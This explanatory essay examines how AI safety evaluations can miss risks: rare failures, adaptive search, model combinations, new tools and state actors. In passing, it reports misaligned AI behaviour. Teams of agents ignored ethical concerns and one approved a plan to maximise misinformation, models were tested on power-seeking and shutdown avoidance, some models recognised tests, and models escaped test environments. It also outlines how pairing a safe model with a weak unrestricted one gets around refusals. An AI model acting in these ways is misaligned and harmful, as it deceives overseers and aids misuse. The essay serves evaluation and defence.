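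The formula comes from extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of rare floods. Jones and colleagues calculate −log(−log p) for every request and fit a straight line to the ten highest values.

The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers compared forecasts from small samples with the highest probabilities in larger ones. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% were. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

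A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 3% could mean anything from 0.3% to 30%. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50. Most experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one specific sentence, which takes little compute but isn't quite the same as measuring whether it gives useful help. In a smaller experiment that counted any response containing a key term, the forecasts correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, when some request would work more than half the time.

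The method also worked fairly well for tendencies. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

These forecasts all assume that later requests resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when attackers adapt or users find new applications. The curve also can't predict a separate kind of failure that left no trace in the sample, such as a response to a secret phrase. Within those limits, the method gives developers an estimate of rare failures in ordinary use that neither a pass rate nor a search can provide.

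### Estimating rates

A search runs most of its tests where failures seem likely, so the share of its tests that fail is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of all conversations of a certain kind, which make up 2% of its use, and never in any others. Its true rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If a search finds this kind of conversation and runs 80% of its tests there, the model will misbehave in 40% of all its tests.

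Evaluators could correct for this if they knew, for example, that the search had used 80% of its tests on 2% of the conversations. But nobody knows how often the situations an AI auditor improvises occur in real life. Anthropic treats Petri's scores as meaningful mainly for comparisons because the proportion of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour is "largely arbitrary". A fixed suite has the same problem unless its questions are a sample from real use.

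The best score from a search is also too high, even as an estimate for that one setup. Suppose evaluators run 100 setups ten times each, and every setup has a true success rate of 40%. There is a 71% chance that at least one setup will succeed eight or more times. Evaluators who report the best score would then claim a success rate of at least 80% for a setup whose true rate is 40%.

The remedy is to test the winner again on tasks that the search never used. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which searches for scaffolds that make agents safer, selects them on 30 tasks and measures them on 100 others. Results on the two sets of tasks can differ greatly. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), one search rewrote a whole scaffold to suit its practice tasks, and the winner then scored 35.0, while the original scaffold scored 43.3. Retesting is especially important for evaluators who want to know the most a model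 can do, because without it they can't tell a lucky score from a real capability.

### Comparing models

Fixed suites make models easy to compare because every model gets the same questions. An adaptive auditor responds to what each model does, so two models may end up in quite different conversations. In the Gemini audits, even five repeats of one ordinary seed were more like five separate audits on a shared topic. The blueprints fixed the files, tools and user in advance, which made the repeats much more alike but gave the auditor less freedom to explore.

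The settings of the search can also change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues ranked models by how strongly they favour themselves when judging their own work against others', and measured how well the rankings agreed under different settings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version, so a large difference between models can persist even when the order of the other models changes.

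Reusing the failures found by searching one model as a test suite can make comparisons with other models unfair. Suppose models A and B each fail in 10% of scenarios, and their failures are unrelated. If evaluators search for 100 scenarios where A fails and then give them to both models, A will fail all 100 and B about 10. For a fair comparison, evaluators would have to search both models equally hard or use scenarios chosen without looking at either model's results.

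### Tests that wear out

Fixed test suites lose their value over time because, according to Anthropic, the questions can end up in the training data of new models, and models can improve until the questions no longer measure anything interesting. An adaptive search can generate new scenarios for each model and make them harder as models improve. Gupta and colleagues produced test suites for four behaviours in a few days.

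Adaptive search can also become less effective over time. Petri's seeds are public, so a developer could train a model to behave well in exactly those situations. Gupta and colleagues warn that models may become better at recognising Bloom's scenarios if these enter future training data, and several models already voiced suspicion during the researchers' tests. Evaluators can delay this by keeping some seeds private and replacing them regularly. But unless they also run older models on the new seeds, it becomes harder to tell whether a new model scores better because it behaves better or because the seeds are easier.

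## What can several models and tools do together that none does alone?

The tests described so far examine one model at a time, but people can use several on the same job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that malicious users the company had banned increasingly seemed to be using more than one AI model. Evaluators who test each model separately can clear them all and still miss something the models can do together.

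### The combination gap

Suppose a harmful job has two parts, and both have to succeed. Model A is skilled but refuses to do part 2. Model B refuses nothing but usually gets part 1 wrong.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| A does part 1, B does part 2 | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The last column multiplies the other two, which assumes that success on one part doesn't affect the chance of success on the other. If evaluators clear any model that succeeds less than 10% of the time, they will clear both. The *combination gap* is

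gap = what the combination achieves − the best that any member achieves alone

or 81 − 4.5 = 76.5 percentage points in this example.

A large gap requires models with different strengths. If A were better than B at both parts, it would be best to give A the whole job. The gap can also be negative, for instance if B can't use A's output.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves with a small example that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. One agent has capability u₁, the other has u₂, and reaching the forbidden capability f requires both. Weyuker's axiom about tests of parts and wholes is a similar principle for ordinary programs, and Spera notes that security researchers have known for decades that harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that use several tools and found such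 joint requirements in 42.6%. These were everyday tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often the result would be dangerous.

The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) counts the orders in which an agent could use the capabilities it gets from add-ons called "skills". A skill with three capabilities allows 15 sequences if the agent uses each capability at most once. Two such skills that share no capabilities allow 1,956 sequences, of which 1,926 require both skills. Someone who vets the skills separately would therefore see 1.5% of the sequences, though most of the others are probably pointless.

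Mathematical analysis can't fully replace testing here. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group. It also proves that no algorithm can predict, for every agent connected to a general-purpose computer, whether the agent will run a dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, the problem is solvable in principle but still intractable. These are worst-case results, so a particular pair of agents may be easy to check.

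### A capable model with a weak partner

Developers train their most capable models to refuse harmful requests. Many weaker open models have less of this training, and users can remove what there is. Someone who wants to do serious harm may therefore find that the capable models refuse and the others lack the skill. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether combining one model of each kind could accomplish harmful tasks that neither would accomplish alone. They call a model safe for a given task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself, because that is how developers usually test.

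The goal in their main experiment was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. The experiment used 300 examples, with three versions of Claude 3 as the capable models and five open models as the weak partners. Each model also tried the job alone, both in one go and in stages. The attempts in stages tested whether dividing up the job is enough without a second model. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the capable models, never succeeded alone.

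| Weak model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The result for Llama 2 70B is the most striking, because both models in the pair would look nearly harmless in separate tests. Mixtral's six-point gain could be chance, and Mixtral did no better with Claude 3 Haiku than alone. Nobody had to jailbreak Opus. It refused harmful requests as intended and contributed only harmless work.

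The other tasks gave similar results. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral succeeded 10.8% of the time, Opus 1.5%, and the two together 21.5%. Together, the image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion produced acceptable explicit images for 14%, 30% and 54% of the prompts in three sets, while the better of the two alone did so for 4%, 2% and 12%. A pair of models also wrote manipulative tweets better than either model alone, but GPT-4 simulated the readers, so this is weak evidence about persuading real people.

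GPT-4 also graded the code, because paying experts to check all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but they could easily affect the smaller gaps. The models are now old, and the programming problems were about as hard as those in an advanced class. The experiment is good evidence that large gaps exist, but not that any pair of current models could cause a catastrophe.

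Testing a helpful-only version of the capable model, one without refusal training, would catch some of these gaps. If that version of Opus can't write the flawed code, a pair that relies on Opus for the difficult part will probably fail too. But if it can, the developer has to rely on the released model's refusals, which a pair may not need to overcome. So combined tests matter most for models that would be dangerous without safeguards. They also matter when the partner has something the capable model lacks, such as a special tool or private information.

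### Teams of agents

A team can also behave differently from its members when all of them are copies of one model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams 12 business tasks in which acting less ethically could bring better commercial results. In ten, the agents acted as consultants, for example advising a bank on raising its profits. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

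Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met the business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. For the consulting tasks, an AI grader measured ethics against a rubric based on Anthropic's published constitution for its models. For the software tasks, the measures were how much misinformation the program recommended and how many sepsis cases it missed. The table shows how much lower the teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

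| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Single agents refused more often than teams, which raised their ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap between single agents and teams on consulting tasks remained for Opus 4.1 when refusals were excluded. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical, though by a smaller margin than the AI grader did.

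The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. Other agents did raise concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced recommendation program approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings but stayed the same in the third, although single agents and teams both behaved better there than before. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that nobody can predict the dynamics of multi-agent systems from tests of single agents. Shen and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that such predictions are unreliable. Across 90 sampled teams of 3 to 16 agents, the gap didn't depend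 strongly on how the team was organised, so evaluators may not need to test every possible team structure.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that safety problems can arise merely because one agent delegates work to another, even when no agent is malicious. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) surveys several studies of groups of agents and points out that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The problems seen in groups may therefore come partly from faults that individual agents already had.

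Combining models has mixed effects on skill too. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) found that one small model fixed fewer than half as many bugs as the best small model, but fixed two that no other small model could. In *Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026), a mixed group of models outperformed its strongest member. But on medical questions, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that groups of three were not reliably safer than their best member, and that all three sometimes gave the same wrong answer. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can leave the group worse off.

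### Pairs and triples

*DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, ranks 14 models on nine kinds of risk, testing each model individually. Those 14 models form

14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs

14 × 13 × 12 / 6 = 364 triples

If it matters which model does which part of a job, there are 182 ways to use two of 14 models and 2,184 ways to use three. With 100 models, there would be 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, even without counting the different ways to assign the parts within each group.

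At $85 a run, testing each of the 91 pairs once would cost $7,735, which is affordable. A developer responsible for only one of the 14 models would have just 13 pairs and 78 triples to test. But each model also has its own prompts, tools and other settings. If both models in a pair have the 12.6 billion configurations of the imaginary model, and they share an actor and context, the pair has about 3 × 10¹⁹ configurations.

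Evaluators could narrow the search by scoring every model on each part of a job. For a job with two parts, this would take 28 tests. They could then multiply the scores to estimate the success rate of all 182 arrangements, as in the example of models A and B, and run only the most worrying pairs. This method would miss problems with handing over work, as well as any way of dividing the job that the evaluators hadn't thought of.

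### What one model adds

A developer might object that it should answer only for the risk its own model adds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for models that create "heightened marginal risk", meaning models that are more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. This is a reasonable principle, since nobody would blame a new web browser for everything people do online. The marginal contribution of a model is

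contribution = best result with the model available − best result without it

But this formula requires testing the models together. In the flawed-code experiment, the best weak model alone scored 25.3%, and the best pair that included Opus scored 49.7%. Opus therefore contributed 24.4 points, which a developer who tested it alone would have missed because it scored zero on its own.

The answer also depends on what was already available. Suppose three different companies had made Opus, Haiku and the open models, and Haiku came out before Opus. The best pair with Haiku scored 42.0%, so Haiku would have contributed 16.7 points and Opus another 7.7. If the limit were 20 points per model, both would pass, even though together they raised the best result by 24.4 points.

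*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how total risk can keep growing while every new model looks acceptable. This can happen if developers compare each model with a world that already contains the riskiest existing models, instead of a world without modern AI. Their policies are inconsistent in saying which comparison they use. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that some companies' frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A company can easily misjudge a competitor's model, and one careless release could lead several others to lower their standards.

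Marginal contribution is still a useful measure if the baseline stays fixed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against comparing a new model with every other model available, and suggests standard tools such as internet searches as a baseline. Evaluators could report what a new model adds to the tools available on a fixed date and what it adds to those available now. The difference would show how much of the increase since that date came from earlier releases.

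### Weaker models that catch up

Another objection is that combinations will soon stop mattering because open models will be able to do the whole job alone. Some evidence supports this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. OpenAI also says that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm in cyberspace.

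If an open model can already do a job alone, testing it on that job in combination with another model adds little. But the most capable models keep improving, so open models may catch up on one task just as a pair of models becomes able to do a harder one. Jones and colleagues found that pairs generally succeeded more often when either model was stronger. Even a temporary gap between what a pair can do and what an open model can do alone can matter, because defenders could use an extra six months to fix vulnerable software.

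Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that a capable model with safeguards could help an open model close about 40% of the gap between them on hazardous chemistry. A developer therefore can't assume that open models would have progressed as fast without its own model.

### A standard weak partner

Developers could pair the model they are testing with an unrestricted open model as part of their usual tests. This would be cheap, make results from different developers comparable, and be realistic, because such open models are easy to find. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in which open models accounted for about a third of all tokens in late 2025.

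The result depends heavily on the partner, though. With Opus, the five weak models produced success rates from 4.0% to 49.7%. Neither a model's size nor its score on the whole task reliably predicted how well it would work with Opus. Llama 2 7B did better than the 13B version, and Mixtral, which scored highest alone, was only the third-best partner. A developer who had chosen Llama 2 13B as the standard partner for testing would have concluded that Opus added very little.

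Testing with a small panel of partner models would be much safer than testing with only one. Two of the five weak models brought the success rate above 40%, and three partners picked at random from the five would include at least one of those two 90% of the time. Evaluators would need to add better open models as they came out, and should keep some of the old ones to compare results over time. The panel would still miss combinations of two closed models with different strengths.

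### Who could run the combined tests

A developer can test its own model together with open-weight models, because anyone can download those. The developer is also better placed to act on the results than the open model's maker, because an update to an open model works only if users choose to install it (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

Companies that build products from several agents should test the whole team, since they choose all the parts and can see how those parts interact. They may know little about the underlying models, but they can at least compare the team with a single agent on the same tasks, as Shen and colleagues did.

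Combinations of rival companies' closed models are the hardest to test, because a company can buy access to a competitor's public product but can't expect to get the helpful-only version. An outside evaluator with access to both companies' helpful-only versions would be better placed to run the tests. Candidates include the UK's AISI, which already tests models from several developers, and the European Commission's AI Office. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), the office has held workshops on how much testing it is proportionate to ask for. Testing a few pairs with complementary strengths would be easier to justify as proportionate than testing all 91.

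Nobody seems to have an ongoing duty to do this work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to capture interdependencies between risks as an unsolved problem, and assigns it jointly to developers, researchers and experts in the relevant fields. With responsibility shared so widely, each group can reasonably assume that another will pay for the tests.

Even a good set of combined tests needs monitoring alongside it, and each company also sees only part of what happens there. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers can run open models on their own computers, so a defender may see only the harmless requests sent to the capable model. They suggest that platforms such as GitHub could look for deliberately flawed code, whichever models wrote it, though this can't stop someone who never uploads the code. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*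 argues more broadly that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how little of an operation one company may see. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. In an earlier case, OpenAI said that a detailed public report from Anthropic had allowed it to link an influence operation it had shut down to the actor behind one on Anthropic's platform.

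## What becomes of an assessment when new tools appear after it?

Suppose evaluators find that a model can't find flaws in a program when it has only the compiled version, which computers can run but people can hardly read. A month later, a volunteer publishes a tool that connects AI models to Ghidra, a free program for reverse-engineering compiled software. The model hasn't changed, and the test result is still true of the configuration the evaluators tested. But if they concluded that the public couldn't use the model to find such flaws, that conclusion may now be false.

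Prompts, scaffolds and the price of computing also change after an assessment, but tools are easier to count. Many developers publish tools on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard way of connecting tools to models. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for public MCP servers. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help remove entries that weren't real servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

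| | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads of servers | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Share of downloads that were action tools | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers built with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone, while other tools only read or analyse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the same study, gives slightly different figures, some of which end a month earlier. In it, action tools start at 24% of downloads, payment servers grow from 46 to over 1,200 by January 2026, and AI helps build 55% of new servers that month.

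These numbers are rough. Downloads count installations rather than uses, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. The total includes abandoned tools but leaves out private ones. Stein dated each tool by when its server first appeared, but read the documentation of older servers in October 2025, so the January 2025 figure may include tools that developers added later that year. If it does, the true growth was faster than the figures show.

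### From 12.5 million pairs to 15.7 billion

With n tools, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

The number of tools grew about 35-fold from the institute's round figure of 5,000, and the number of pairs grew about 1,260-fold, from 12.5 million to 15.7 billion. If evaluators had tested every pair in January 2025, the same tests would have covered 0.08% of pairs by February 2026.

Limiting how many tools can be switched on at once greatly increases the number of tests needed to cover every pair. By the formula for on/off factors, a covering array can include every pair of settings in 16 tests for 5,000 tools and 22 tests for 177,436, but those tests would switch on thousands of tools at once. OpenAI's limit was 128. A test with 128 tools covers 8,128 pairs, so testing every pair of tools together would take at least 1,538 tests for 5,000 tools and 1.9 million for 177,436. At $85 a run, the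 minimum cost rises from about $131,000 to $165 million. With 128 tools switched on, some would probably also interfere with one another.

### Duplicates, unused tools and browsers

Most of these tools probably don't matter to a safety assessment. Many duplicate each other, hardly anyone uses most of them, and a model with a web browser and a code runner can already do much of what they offer. Stein points out that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if it has the login details, or through code if it has an access token.

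Use does seem to be concentrated. The technology publisher O'Reilly (2025) looked at the GitHub stars, which are similar to "likes", given to 2,874 MCP servers. The top ten servers had 45.7% of the stars, and the top 10% had 88.3%. Stars are a poor measure of use, but Stein's download data show a similar pattern. General-purpose tools, such as browsers, make up 14% of tools but 45% of downloads. Servers from registered companies provide 5% of tools but account for 58% of downloads.

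This helps evaluators who want to know about ordinary use. The top 10% of O'Reilly's servers form about 41,000 pairs, 1% of all possible pairs in that collection, and the top ten servers form 45. Running each of those 45 pairs once on a single task would cost under $4,000.

Duplicates, however, affect the size of the problem more than its growth. If only one tool in 100 did anything distinctive, the number of distinctive tools would still have risen from 50 to about 1,770, and the number of pairs from 1,225 to 1.6 million. Growth would be slower if duplicates were becoming more common, which is plausible now that AI helps write so many servers. Popularity is also a poor guide to misuse, since an attacker needs only one suitable tool, however few stars it has.

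The argument about browsers is stronger, but an agent that can reach a service may not be able to use it well. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave MCP tools to agents that could already operate a computer through its screen. The tools made most models more accurate and let them finish in fewer steps, so the screen alone had not given them everything they needed. The paper suggests that even tools with no direct use for a task can help by steering the model away from irrelevant approaches.

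Dedicated tools can also let a model use fewer tokens. O'Reilly notes that a browsing agent may have to read several pages of boilerplate to find something that a single request to a service's programming interface would return. Suppose a job needs 200 lookups, each using 10,000 tokens through a browser or 500 through a dedicated tool. The whole job takes 2 million tokens with the browser and 100,000 with the tool. A model limited to 1 million tokens would fail in the original assessment and might succeed once the tool came out.

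Some tools give a model access that a browser or code runner alone does not. A model can't operate a laboratory robot until someone connects the robot, however good the code it writes. A model should be tested again with such a tool, even if the tool is rare.

I think the objection is mostly right about the number of tools, but it doesn't make an old assessment safe to rely on. An assessment will stay accurate for longer if the evaluators gave the model a good browser, a code runner and a large token budget, because the model could in principle write some missing tools for itself during the test. But if it wasn't capable enough to do so, a newer model may write them later, and the old model can then use them.

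### Gains after training

Tools are one of several ways to improve a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put these improvements on a common scale, the *compute-equivalent gain*:

gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing used to train the model, and C′ is what it would take to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. One example is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing. On those tests, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have.

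| Improvement | Gain on some benchmarks | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13× | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Over 9× | None | 10× |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10× | None | About 80× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26× | About 0.05% | 200× |

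Most of the surveyed improvements raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Improving a leading model was therefore within the budget of many people who could never afford to train one.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain applies to particular benchmarks, so a calculator that is equivalent to a 20-fold increase on arithmetic may not help at all with chemistry. The figures are also old, and because developers now train models to use tools and reason step by step, an assessment of a current model already includes much of what was new in 2023.

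More recent results, such as Claude Opus 4.7's GAIA scores with different scaffolds and tools, suggest that large gains are still possible. These results are hard to put on the same scale because converting benchmark points into compute would require a series of similar models with known training budgets.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin, which they call a buffer. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an earlier version called for a sixfold buffer, which the company replaced in October 2024 with informal estimates of future progress. Anthropic (2026) explains that its techniques could not give confident predictions about such a buffer. Many single improvements in the 2023 survey exceeded a factor of six on some benchmark, so a buffer of that size might not have lasted long anyway.

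### Deciding what to test again

Software makers have a similar problem whenever they change a program or update something it depends on. *Regression testing* means rerunning old tests after a change to check that what used to work still works. If the tests take seconds, the simplest policy is to run all of them every time.

When that takes too long, testers can record which lines of code each test runs. After a change, they repeat only the tests that run a changed line. In the four-line program that divides a token budget, for example, tests with short tasks never reach line 3, so a change to that line can't affect them, provided the program behaves the same way every time. Testers who still have too many tests can start with those that cover the most serious failures or have caught the most bugs.

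Evaluators have no such record for a language model. A new tool's description becomes part of the text the model reads, so it can change an answer even when the model never calls the tool. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped identifying an anemometer when it had access to a weather tool.

Regression tests check whether something that used to work has stopped working. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities instead need to know whether a model can now do something it previously couldn't, so the most useful tests to repeat are the ones it failed.

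A rough substitute for the programmer's record would be a note of why each attempt failed. Suppose a model failed all 70 tasks in a hacking test, and the evaluators noted for 20 of them that it couldn't make sense of compiled code. When the Ghidra tool appears, they know which 20 tasks to repeat. They wouldn't need to repeat any for a new calendar tool. Five attempts at each of the 20 tasks would cost $8,500 at $85 a run, compared with $29,750 for all 70.

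These notes would sometimes be wrong. A model that gets past one obstacle may meet another that nobody had noticed, and two new tools may help only when used together. Evaluators should therefore also repeat a few of the other 50 tasks and occasionally rerun the whole set.

### What makes developers reassess a model

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how company safety policies generally commit developers to test whether their models are approaching dangerous levels of capability. The policies differ in what makes a developer test again after release.

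The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes furthest towards covering outside tools. Developers who sign it must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the model is safe. Examples include further training, "access to additional tools", more inference compute, new ways of building the model into other systems, and serious incidents. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers who don't follow the code must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

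The code doesn't restrict who can supply the additional tools, so a tool from a stranger on GitHub seems to count. It also calls for developers to consider other software that people might foreseeably combine with the model. The word "materially" creates a difficulty, because perhaps none of the roughly 172,000 tools that appeared between January 2025 and February 2026 would have materially undermined an assessment by itself, even if together they did. Also, a developer that didn't make the change itself only has to act within a reasonable time after learning of it.

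OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the code, gives a narrower list of examples: further training, serious incidents, and changes in the model's use or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. It doesn't mention additional tools or inference compute.

Both documents also call for a check every six months on a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. Under the code, a developer can skip the check if the model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) haven't changed. OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. A new outside tool changes a model's affordances, but someone could argue that it doesn't change its capabilities.

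This omission is odd because OpenAI's definition of its highest level of biological risk includes tools. A model can reach that level if someone can connect it to tools and equipment that let it complete the full process of making a biological threat without human help. A new laboratory tool could therefore raise an unchanged model to that level. However, the framework allows lighter tests when OpenAI has reason to think a model's risks have changed. The company's other rules may also cover outside tools, since OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

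Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule, publishing a risk report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses a model separately if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, or if a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. New outside tools don't by themselves trigger a report or a separate analysis.

| | Regular review | Do the listed triggers mention new tools? |
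|---|---|---|
| EU code | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes, without saying whose |
| OpenAI | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | No, only integrations into its own systems |
| Anthropic | Every three to six months for all public models | No |

With a regular review, nobody needs to notice a particular tool or decide whether it is important. The review also catches many small changes that add up. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, though the current version no longer has that rule. But a regular review catches the effect of new tools only if evaluators test the model with them instead of repeating old results.

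If the number of tools kept growing at its average pace from January 2025 to February 2026, it would rise about fivefold in the six months between reviews, and the number of possible pairs of tools would rise about 27-fold. With reviews every three months, the number of pairs would still rise about fivefold between them. More frequent reviews could also be worse. Anthropic used to test every three months but lengthened the interval because the schedule left its teams too little time to improve their methods and get the model to perform at its best.

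Reassessing a model only when its developer adds a tool to its own products would often be too late. In a harmless example from Stein, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own product in April 2025 and OpenAI did so that August, delays of four and eight months.

Developers could instead say in advance which new tools would lead them to test again. The EU code already leaves room for this in the developer's report, since its first example of a reason to update the report is that a condition listed in it has been met. The developer of the model that couldn't read compiled code could list "a public tool that makes compiled code readable to the model". Somebody would still have to watch for such a tool, but they would know what to look for among the thousands that appear each month.

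## Can evaluators stand in for a state weapons or cyber programme?

Governments usually keep the tools of their spies and weapons scientists secret. To rule out misuse by a state, evaluators would therefore have to judge what a model could do with software, data and expertise that they have never seen. By contrast, when a volunteer publishes a tool on GitHub, the model's developer can see it and test the model again if necessary.

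Barnett and Thiergart set a clear standard for tests of misuse: evaluators must be better than attackers at finding what a model can do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If evaluators search at least as well as an attacker and find no way to cause harm with the model, the attacker probably won't find one either.
2. Evaluators can probably out-search amateurs, who lack money and expertise.
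3. They may not be able to out-search a state, which can have plenty of both.
4. They can't tell how far they fall short, because the full abilities of states are classified and public information supports only limited guesses.

At the fourth step, states pose a different problem from other attackers, because evaluators can't recruit a foreign weapons programme and watch what it manages to do with a model, as they can with a hundred novices.

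In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart add that it may be especially hard to think of every route to harm that a state would find, even with help from threat assessors and specialists. Evaluators could get the most out of a model on every test and still miss a route they had no test for. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators were not yet meeting the standard for any attacker and were very likely to overlook important routes or underestimate what models could do.

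### What a state has that a test team lacks

A state's most obvious advantages over outside evaluators are staff and time. It can keep a large team working on a model for years, while evaluators may get a few days with it before its release.

A laboratory can matter even more, because it lets people use a model that is usually wrong. CSIS describes harmless research in which scientists used AI to design thousands of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked, or about 5%. If each design has an independent 5% chance of working, someone who can test 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. An evaluator who scores a model on its first answer could therefore judge it useless for a job that a well-equipped laboratory could do with it.

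States also have knowledge that no evaluator can look up. They can use records of their past work to ask a model better questions and to fine-tune it. An intelligence agency that collects previously unknown software flaws could train a model on them, which Wallace and colleagues did not do with gpt-oss.

A state may also have the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart report that experts believed determined states could steal the weights of leading models, and mention that some may already have done so. Whoever steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot monitor how they use it or cut off their access.

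Finally, a state can attack a foreign network or run a forbidden experiment, see what goes wrong and correct it, whereas evaluators have to test on harmless substitutes. CSIS argues that evaluators shouldn't try to reproduce advanced laboratories or military systems perfectly in safe tests, because models have recently escaped from their test environments.

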